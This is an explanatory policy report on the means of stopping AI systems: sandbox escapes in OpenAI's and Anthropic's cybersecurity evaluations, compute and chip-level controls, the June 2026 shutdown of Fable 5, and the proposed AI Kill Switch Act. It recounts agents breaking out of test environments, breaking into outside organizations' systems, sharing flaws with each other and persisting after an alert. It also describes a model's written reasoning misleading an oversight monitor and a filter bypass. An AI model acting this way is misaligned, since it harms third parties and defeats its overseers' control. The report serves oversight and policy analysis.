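Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On July 17, the day after the announcement, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert came after 11 days, and staff then took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. During those hours, the agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own research systems. An automatic cutoff at 12:03 might have prevented this, but it would have come six days too late for Hugging Face. The last known version of the model kept running until ten days after the alert, which shows that stopping every copy can take much longer than stopping the first.

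The repair of July 5 and 6 is the best evidence on whether revoking access works. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known routes and rebuilt the affected service, which was running by 01:16 on July 6. Less than 47 hours later, agents found a different flaw and used it to reach the internet.

Poor configuration contributed to the incident. Before the repair, many of OpenAI's research programs shared one credential, which the cyber agencies advise against. But OpenAI also blames previously unknown software flaws, indirect network connections, and unexpected cooperation between agents. It concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

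The tasks themselves pushed agents toward the limits. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked. A company could reduce this pressure by giving its agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible.

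Instructions are not boundary controls, but they can also make a model less likely to attack systems outside its task. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran a model with the software and instructions from its commercial coding product. The model's tendency to attack such systems fell to less than 1 percent of its level under the simpler research setup. OpenAI measured this on only one evaluation, which it designed after it knew what had gone wrong.

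### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found agents that had got out without having to break anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. (The agents in the AISI incident, by contrast, had internet access on purpose.)

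No one noticed the three cases when they happened, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the cases by July 24. It notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not detected anything.

The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The stop took less than a day once someone looked, so detection accounted for almost all of the response time.

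Anthropic at first called these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. Its later assessment was harsher. Researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The models reached real systems because of a misconfiguration, but that does not excuse what they did there.

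The assessment also confirms that what an agent writes can mislead a monitor. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block an action before it runs, caught these behaviors reliably in tests. A different monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled it too. A rule that blocked all outside connections would have worked regardless of what the model wrote.

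Newer models exploit such gaps less often. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, an agent could succeed only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside it.

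| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is a real improvement, but the difference between the last two models is about four scenarios and could easily be chance. Even 3.1 percent is a lot for an agent that runs many times. If each of 100 similar runs had an independent 3.1 percent chance of crossing the boundary, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 96 percent. Ordinary work should give an agent a reason to cross the boundary much less often than these scenarios did.

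The figures measure how often a model uses a gap in a sandbox, but not whether a well-built sandbox has one. They may also understate what the models would do outside a test. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, except for the version of it that Anthropic sells with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real settings harder to predict.

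### Bad configuration or a limit of the approach?

Anthropic's four cases were failures of configuration. The company believes that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, and it is almost certainly right, since the models had no barrier to get past. OpenAI's incident involved both configuration failures and unknown flaws. As far as the public record shows, better settings would have made the agents' work harder but would not have removed those flaws.

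Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low severity. But when Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through to off-limits resources outside the sandbox. Models did use several misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. A carefully maintained sandbox can evidently contain current models much of the time.

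Defenders have an advantage in finding a sandbox's unknown flaws, because they can have a model attack it before they rely on it. Both companies now do this. Fixing those flaws doesn't secure the sandbox permanently, so defenders have to keep testing it. OpenAI points out that several unrelated changes over a few weeks can combine to open a new gap, and a more capable model may find flaws that the last one missed.

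Using several barriers helps if they fail for different reasons. If an agent has a one in ten chance of getting through each of three barriers, and the chances are independent, it gets through all three one time in 1,000. If one administrator password controls all three, the chance may be close to one in ten. OpenAI is now adding two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest work, and the benefit will depend on how few points of failure they share. Communication between agents weakens even good barriers, because an agent that finds a flaw can tell the others.

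A test could separate the two explanations. Inspectors would first confirm that a sandbox matched its written specification and had every available security fix. They would then instruct successive models to try to escape, under close supervision, with the sandbox inside a second one that had no internet connection. Anthropic already asks its outside testers to do something similar before an evaluation. After each escape, the inspectors would record whether the cause was a departure from the specification or a previously unknown flaw, then fix it and repeat the test.

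If escapes stopped once the settings were right, configuration would be the main problem, but if each new model kept finding unknown flaws, access limits would not be enough by themselves, however careful the setup. Telling the models to escape also avoids a weakness of Anthropic's November test, because it gives a model that suspects a test less reason to behave well. A model could still hide its ability, so human experts should attack the same sandbox for comparison.

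Detection needs a separate test. Testers could give agents ordinary work, including some impossible tasks, and place a harmless but forbidden file within reach. They would time how long an alarm took to go off after an agent opened the file, and how long any service kept accepting requests from that agent or its helpers after the alarm.

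## Can computing power be used as a brake?

An agent that gets out of its sandbox still needs chips to run on, so whoever operates those chips can slow or stop it, often within minutes of deciding to. Most other forms of compute governance take months or years to have an effect. They influence which AI systems people build, but do little about one already running. Controls inside the chip could in principle work quickly and without the operator's cooperation, but so far they exist only as designs and simulations.

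### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments look to compute as a way to control AI. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a buyer. Regulators can count operations, so they can write a numerical threshold into a rule. Training data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control, because anyone with a copy can make another.

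If 100,000 chips draw a kilowatt each, they need 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. A power meter can reveal a site of that size, but it can't show whether the site is training an AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

Only a few firms can make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so a government that persuades those firms can influence most of the supply. Ansari warns that this concentration is declining and may last only about as long as engineers would need to develop controls built into the chips.

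### Legal thresholds on training

A common rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a language model:

**Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

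Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in under three days.

The Act presumes that a model above the EU threshold has "high impact capabilities" and requires its developer to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it does not require a halt. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a worldwide threshold that would halt training. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous capabilities because a test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. A developer can also estimate a run's compute before it starts, so the halt could come before the dangerous model exists.

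Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models cross a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. At that rate, raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as some researchers recommend, would make up for only about 20 months of growth. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in three years.

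Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold, lowering it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This seems workable, but it requires the capability tests that the threshold was supposed to replace. Regulators also depend on developers' own figures, and Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them.

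A training threshold doesn't help control a model once it is in use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter agent that reads and writes a million tokens uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is one fifty-millionth of the 10^26 FLOP training threshold, and it could easily be enough computation for the agent to break into a company's computer systems.

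### Cut-off by cloud providers

A cloud provider still controls the chips it rents out, so it can cut off a customer without the customer's help. It does this by sending a command to its own machines, which could take effect in seconds or minutes. Most of the response time therefore goes to finding the problem and deciding what to do about it.

Providers already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic they need. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. It would also be the wrong tool for an emergency, because power and traffic records do not show whether an agent is paying invoices or stealing money. The provider would probably learn of the harm from a victim or from the agent's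 developer.

Customers can also split up their work among providers. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A customer that divided the run equally among ten providers would use about 7 million chip-hours at each, so a warning set at half the threshold would never go off. Providers could catch this by pooling their records, but they would have to share customer information with competitors.

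Some developers run their own data centers, so the company whose agent has gone wrong would have to cut off the computing power itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was willing to stop its agents but took ten days after the alert to find the last running version of the main model. It had trouble working out what was running where, and an outside provider might know even less.

### Licences that expire

Governments may also want to stop chips whose owner refuses to cooperate, such as smuggled ones. They could do this with an expiring licence, which lets a chip work only while it holds a current permission from an outside authority. An owner who disconnects the chip from the internet or shields it from radio also blocks the renewal, so the chip stops when its licence expires. The same steps could block an "off" signal and leave the chip running.

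Once the authority decides to refuse renewal, the chip can keep running for at most one licence period. With a 30-day licence, it stops within 30 days, or after 15 days on average if the decision is equally likely to come at any point in the period. The table applies this to the faulty payment agent from the first section, which loses $1,000 a second.

| Licence period | Longest wait | Average wait | Average loss |
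|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | $1.8 million |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | $43 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | $1.3 billion |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | $3.9 billion |

The effect also depends on how many chips the work needs at once. If 100,000 chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 3,300 would stop each day once renewals ended. A training run that needs all the chips would be disrupted almost immediately, but an agent that needs only a few could keep moving to chips whose licences had not yet expired.

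A short licence period stops chips sooner but makes failures of the licensing service more dangerous. If licences last one day, a day-long outage stops every chip, including those in hospitals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests making licences last for days to allow time to restore communications or deliver renewals another way, such as by satellite or by carrying a storage device to the site.

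*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that stop unless their owner installs an update regularly, for example every three months. The authority could shorten this interval in a dangerous period. However, an uncooperative owner would not install the update that shortens it, so the chip would run until the old interval ended. The authority would therefore have to shorten the interval before the emergency.

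### Petrie's embedded off-switches

Petrie's own design puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, which works only with permission. To get permission, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. The authority signs it with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each request uses a new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

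The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, and each operation uses up one unit, so the allowance limits work rather than time. An allowance meant to last 30 days at full speed would last 120 days at a quarter of the speed. This weakens the licence as a deadline, but the chip can still do only a fixed amount of work before it stops.

The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

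Using so many blocks is meant to reverse attackers' usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness. They would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions the blocks control. Doing this by physically editing the circuits would take thousands of very precise changes to each chip.

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That is $100,000 a chip, so the design would meet its goal if every chip cost more than that to unlock. It would fail if attackers could spend most of the money developing one method and then apply it cheaply to every chip. Testing this requires real chips and a well-funded team trying to unlock them.

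The keys may be a weaker point than the chips. Anyone who stole the authority's secret key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently stop the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each use of a key. The paper does not specify who those parties should be.

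Ansari describes other designs with different trade-offs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would seal the AI chip and one supervising processor in the same enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest and least secure option is to adapt the counters that Nvidia's H100 chips already use to measure their own performance. Engineers built those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

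None of these designs is close to widespread use. Ansari cites one assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls. Another estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if the firms had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would not be in use until some time between late 2031 and 2034.

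### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Stopping a chip completely also halts any harmless work on it, so people are reluctant to order a stop when the evidence is uncertain. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes slowing AI work instead, by restricting the chip's memory, and describes four controls that chip designers could build from familiar parts.

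A language model works in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt at once, reusing the same data many times. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token must wait for data to arrive from memory. The two phases therefore respond to different restrictions. The table gives the simulated loss of speed when a control cuts a resource to one-eighth of normal or makes a delay eight times as long.

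| What the control restricts | Loss of speed when reading | Loss of speed when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching that cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the cache replies | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the small memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

An operator would probably need at least two of the controls. If an agent's model spends a fifth of its time reading and the rest writing, cutting only the reading speed by 80 percent makes the job take 1.8 times as long, while cutting only the writing speed by 80 percent makes it take 4.2 times as long.

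The controls switch in a single clock cycle. In the simulations of the reading phase, the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, depending on the control. At the simulated clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 millionths of a second, though the paper gives about 50 thousandths, apparently by mistake. Most of the six other kinds of work, including scientific computing and graphics, slowed much less than the language models did. The main exception was a physics simulation that also relies on the memory inside each core.

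If an 80 percent slowdown cut the faulty agent's losses from $1,000 to $200 a second, it would lose $120,000 instead of $600,000 in the ten minutes a person might need to stop it. But an agent with access to other chips could move its work to them.

These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip, introduced in 2020, so they provide little evidence of how well the controls would resist tampering. Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the hardware, and they leave it to others to detect dangerous behavior. They suggest that an outside authority could send a signed command to slow the chip, but an owner could block that command like any other stop signal. A designer could avoid this by making the chip run at a fifth of its normal speed once its licence expired. A mistaken refusal to renew the licence would then do less harm than if the chip stopped completely.

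### What control over compute can miss

Many powerful chips are already in use without such controls, and a new requirement would not change them. Supporters can reply that these chips would soon provide only a small share of total computing power. If each year's new chips had twice the combined computing power of the previous year's, and all of them had controls, the older chips would provide about 6 percent of the total after four years. That would make it harder to train a leading model in secret, but 6 percent of the world's AI computing power could still run a very large number of agents.

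Developers may also avoid limits on large data centers by spreading a training run across many small ones. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters above a certain speed and network capacity. Two clusters might have escaped the rule if each was below the reporting threshold and the connection between them was slow.

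Slow connections used to make it impractical to train a large model across separate sites. If each site has to send a two-byte correction for every one of a trillion parameters, one exchange takes about 4.4 hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. A run of 17 trillion tokens in batches of 17 million has a million steps, so exchanging corrections after each step would take about 500 years. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that exchanges corrections about 500 times less often, though they tested it on far smaller models. At that rate the exchanges would take about a year, or five weeks with a connection ten times as fast.

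Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a register of chip sales could still reveal it. Licences inside the chips would also work wherever the chips were. Rules that target only large buildings or fast networks are most likely to miss a split run.

Published models are a harder problem, because their users can skip most of the training. When a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download and run it. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. The authority could in theory require licences for even that few chips, but it would have to supervise small businesses and university departments as well as the largest developers.

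Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights so that only approved chips can run it. This could protect models that companies have kept private, but it can't stop people from running a model they have already downloaded. They also accept that their system could govern only the most advanced AI. Preventing harm from small models would require other protections, such as access limits on the systems those models might attack.

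Compute governance works best against dangers that require a lot of new training. Supporters think the worst dangers will come from models that need this much training, and if they are right, a control that misses small systems is still worth having. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained, so a limit on the next training run would not have stopped them.

### US law and Nvidia's objections

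The US bill closest to requiring controls in chips is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling to China. The version put before Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, published the next day. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

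The act would help the government find chips but not stop them from running. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. It states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That wording does not clearly forbid the department from requiring either one later. The text also does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Eastland reports that negotiators made only minimal changes to the bill, but they had not yet published the final version.

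Companies could meet the requirement through inspections or by timing messages. In a timing check, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of that computer. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

Other measures deal with renting chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the rule can also cover chips already on site if the operator starts using them for such a customer. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department wider power over rentals, but only the House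 had passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. Export rules normally affect who can build a powerful model, although the government also used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two finished models.

Nvidia has opposed kill switches in chips since at least August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible tracking in one of its products. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company argues that they would create single points of failure, damage trust in American technology and build in a permanent flaw that users could not control. Its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centers, so a malicious shutdown could endanger lives.

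Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while giving officials a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it made people trust encryption less. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, which is consistent with its own Sentry tool.

The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off. But the danger is real for chips that accept a remote stop command, because anyone who stole the key could shut them down everywhere. Expiring licences carry less of this risk, because a thief could use the licensing key only to keep chips running. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block renewals until the licences ran out, which gives the owners some warning. Limiting the requirement to data center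 chips would also leave out most medical scanners.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a mechanism that everyone knows about and can inspect, so Nvidia's objection to secret backdoors does not apply. The objection about user control does apply, because a licence is useful only if the owner cannot override it. Even with an open design, whether that is acceptable depends on who issues the licences.

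Nvidia has become more willing to track chips. On November 30, 2026, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that doesn't comply. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which also includes Nvidia, says a tracking requirement could be costly, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

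### Which levers could act during an incident

Only a cut-off by the operator or cloud provider is both fast and available now. The times in the table are measured from the moment someone decides to act.

| Lever | Time to take effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold on training | Weeks or months; no effect on finished models | In EU law, but does not require a halt |
| Limits on chip exports | Usually months or years | In force in the United States |
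| Cut-off by the operator or cloud provider | Seconds or minutes for each known machine | Available |
| Expiring chip licence | Up to the full licence period | Design only |
| Throttling inside the chip | Less than a thousandth of a second after the chip accepts the command | Simulated |

In the July 2026 incident, nothing triggered by OpenAI's alert on July 19 could have protected Hugging Face, but controls in the chips could have stopped the model earlier. If an authority had refused that day to renew the licences on all of OpenAI's research chips, and the licences were daily, the last version of the model would have stopped by July 20, nine days before staff found it. With 30-day licences, it could have run until August 18. The refusal would also have stopped all of OpenAI's other research on those chips, so the authority would have needed strong evidence, which nobody had on the first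 day.

Throttling might have been easier to order on weak evidence. If OpenAI had slowed every research chip by 80 percent for a day while its staff investigated, it would have lost most of a day's work. A company can get a similar effect without new hardware by deciding in advance which jobs to pause or move to fewer chips after an alert. Chip controls would help most where the operator cannot be trusted to do this.

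## Who may order a stop, on what evidence and at what cost?

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable AI models within hours. Officials relied on export controls, because no American law written for AI lets them halt a running system. Nobody had settled beforehand what evidence such an order needs, who reviews it or when it ends. Most laws elsewhere don't settle these questions either.

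### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests related to cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration.

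| June 12, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, a caller gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | A letter from the Commerce Department imposes export controls |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

The letter required a licence to export the models or transfer them within the United States, with penalties for disobeying, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the models. To comply, Anthropic shut the models down completely, which the letter had not ordered, because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

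The shutdown came nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. The faulty payment agent from the first section would have lost about $32 million in that time. Sending the commands was probably a small part of the delay, since the two sides spent much of the day arguing.

The government has not published its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under these rules, the Commerce Department can send one company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

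Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but uncertain. A model's weights fit the definition of technology well, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, so in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use.

### Was the evidence good enough?

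David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow. The company had seen it reveal only a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release.

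Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are easy to repeat. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed inconsistent with the report.

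On the public evidence, the bypass did not justify a shutdown lasting weeks. A short pause is easier to defend, because officials could not know within hours how far the bypass reached. A sensible law would therefore require more evidence the longer a stop lasts. Credible suspicion might justify 24 hours, and anything longer would require a test by someone independent of both sides. A good first test here would have been to compare what the bypass made possible with what other public models can already do.

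Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The June bypass would score low on added ability. A shared scale should shorten disputes. But companies would have an incentive to score their own models leniently, so an outside body should check the scores.

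### What Anthropic did to get its models back

On June 26 the government allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, which was 19 days after the order.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the dispute still inconveniences users. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

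The company also made broader commitments to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of these may well improve safety, but joint research has little to do with repairing one bypass, and a government that can keep a product offline indefinitely can ask for much more than a repair.

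### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23 in response to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The details here come from the sponsor's July 13 draft of the bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

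Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Of the four required powers, suspension is the most useful for AI agents because it could stop one harmful kind of activity while everyone else kept working.

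The Secretary could order a stop after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

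The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check its compliance by audit or inspection.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, so a stop as long as June's could end before any judge ruled.

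Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. The larger penalty would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, could afford to disobey for a while, although the government could also ask a court to intervene. Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this clause could excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency.

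By October 5 the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, and the legislative tracker PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes on it. In August, Lieu had called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

### Would the bill have helped in July?

The incident that prompted the bill might not have qualified under it, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

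The government could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still running, and that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". Developers need the exclusion for testing so that they can provoke bad behavior without risking a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection and close the gap by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

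The bill also may not cover models that a company uses only internally. It applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earns revenue from it. If "such technology" means the particular system that misbehaved, an unreleased model would meet neither condition.

Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The agents broke in between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not link them to the break-in until July 20. It would then have had 15 days to report the incident, so it could have waited until August 4, six days after it found and stopped the last running version of the model. The government might have learned of the incident sooner from Hugging Face, and an order could then have sped up the search for remaining copies. The duty to be able to stop a model would probably have helped more than an order, because OpenAI would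 have had to know in July where all copies of the model were running.

The bill would not have covered the June dispute either, because a person getting past a model's filters is not one of the four incidents. Officials could still have used export controls, so the bill's rules on evidence and review would not have protected Anthropic. To reduce the room for abuse, Congress would also have to limit the use of older powers for the same purpose.

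### Powers to stop AI elsewhere

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. They are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labeling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Some of these create a public power to order a stop:

| Place | Who may order a stop | When | What stops |
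|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission | At its discretion | Sale or supply of a general-purpose model |
| South Korea | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | The system or service |
| Vietnam | The responsible state agency | When necessary after a serious incident | The system |
| China (chatbots that imitate people) | Regulators | If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |

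Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The request is binding in practice, because ignoring it can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has been in force since August 2, 2026. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies escaped their test environments.

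Article 93 concerns models on the market, so it fits a dangerous product better than an experiment inside a company. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue the Act's research exemption covers such experiments. European and American lawmakers may therefore have left the same gap. Article 14 requires a stop button that acts on a running system, but no public authority may use it.

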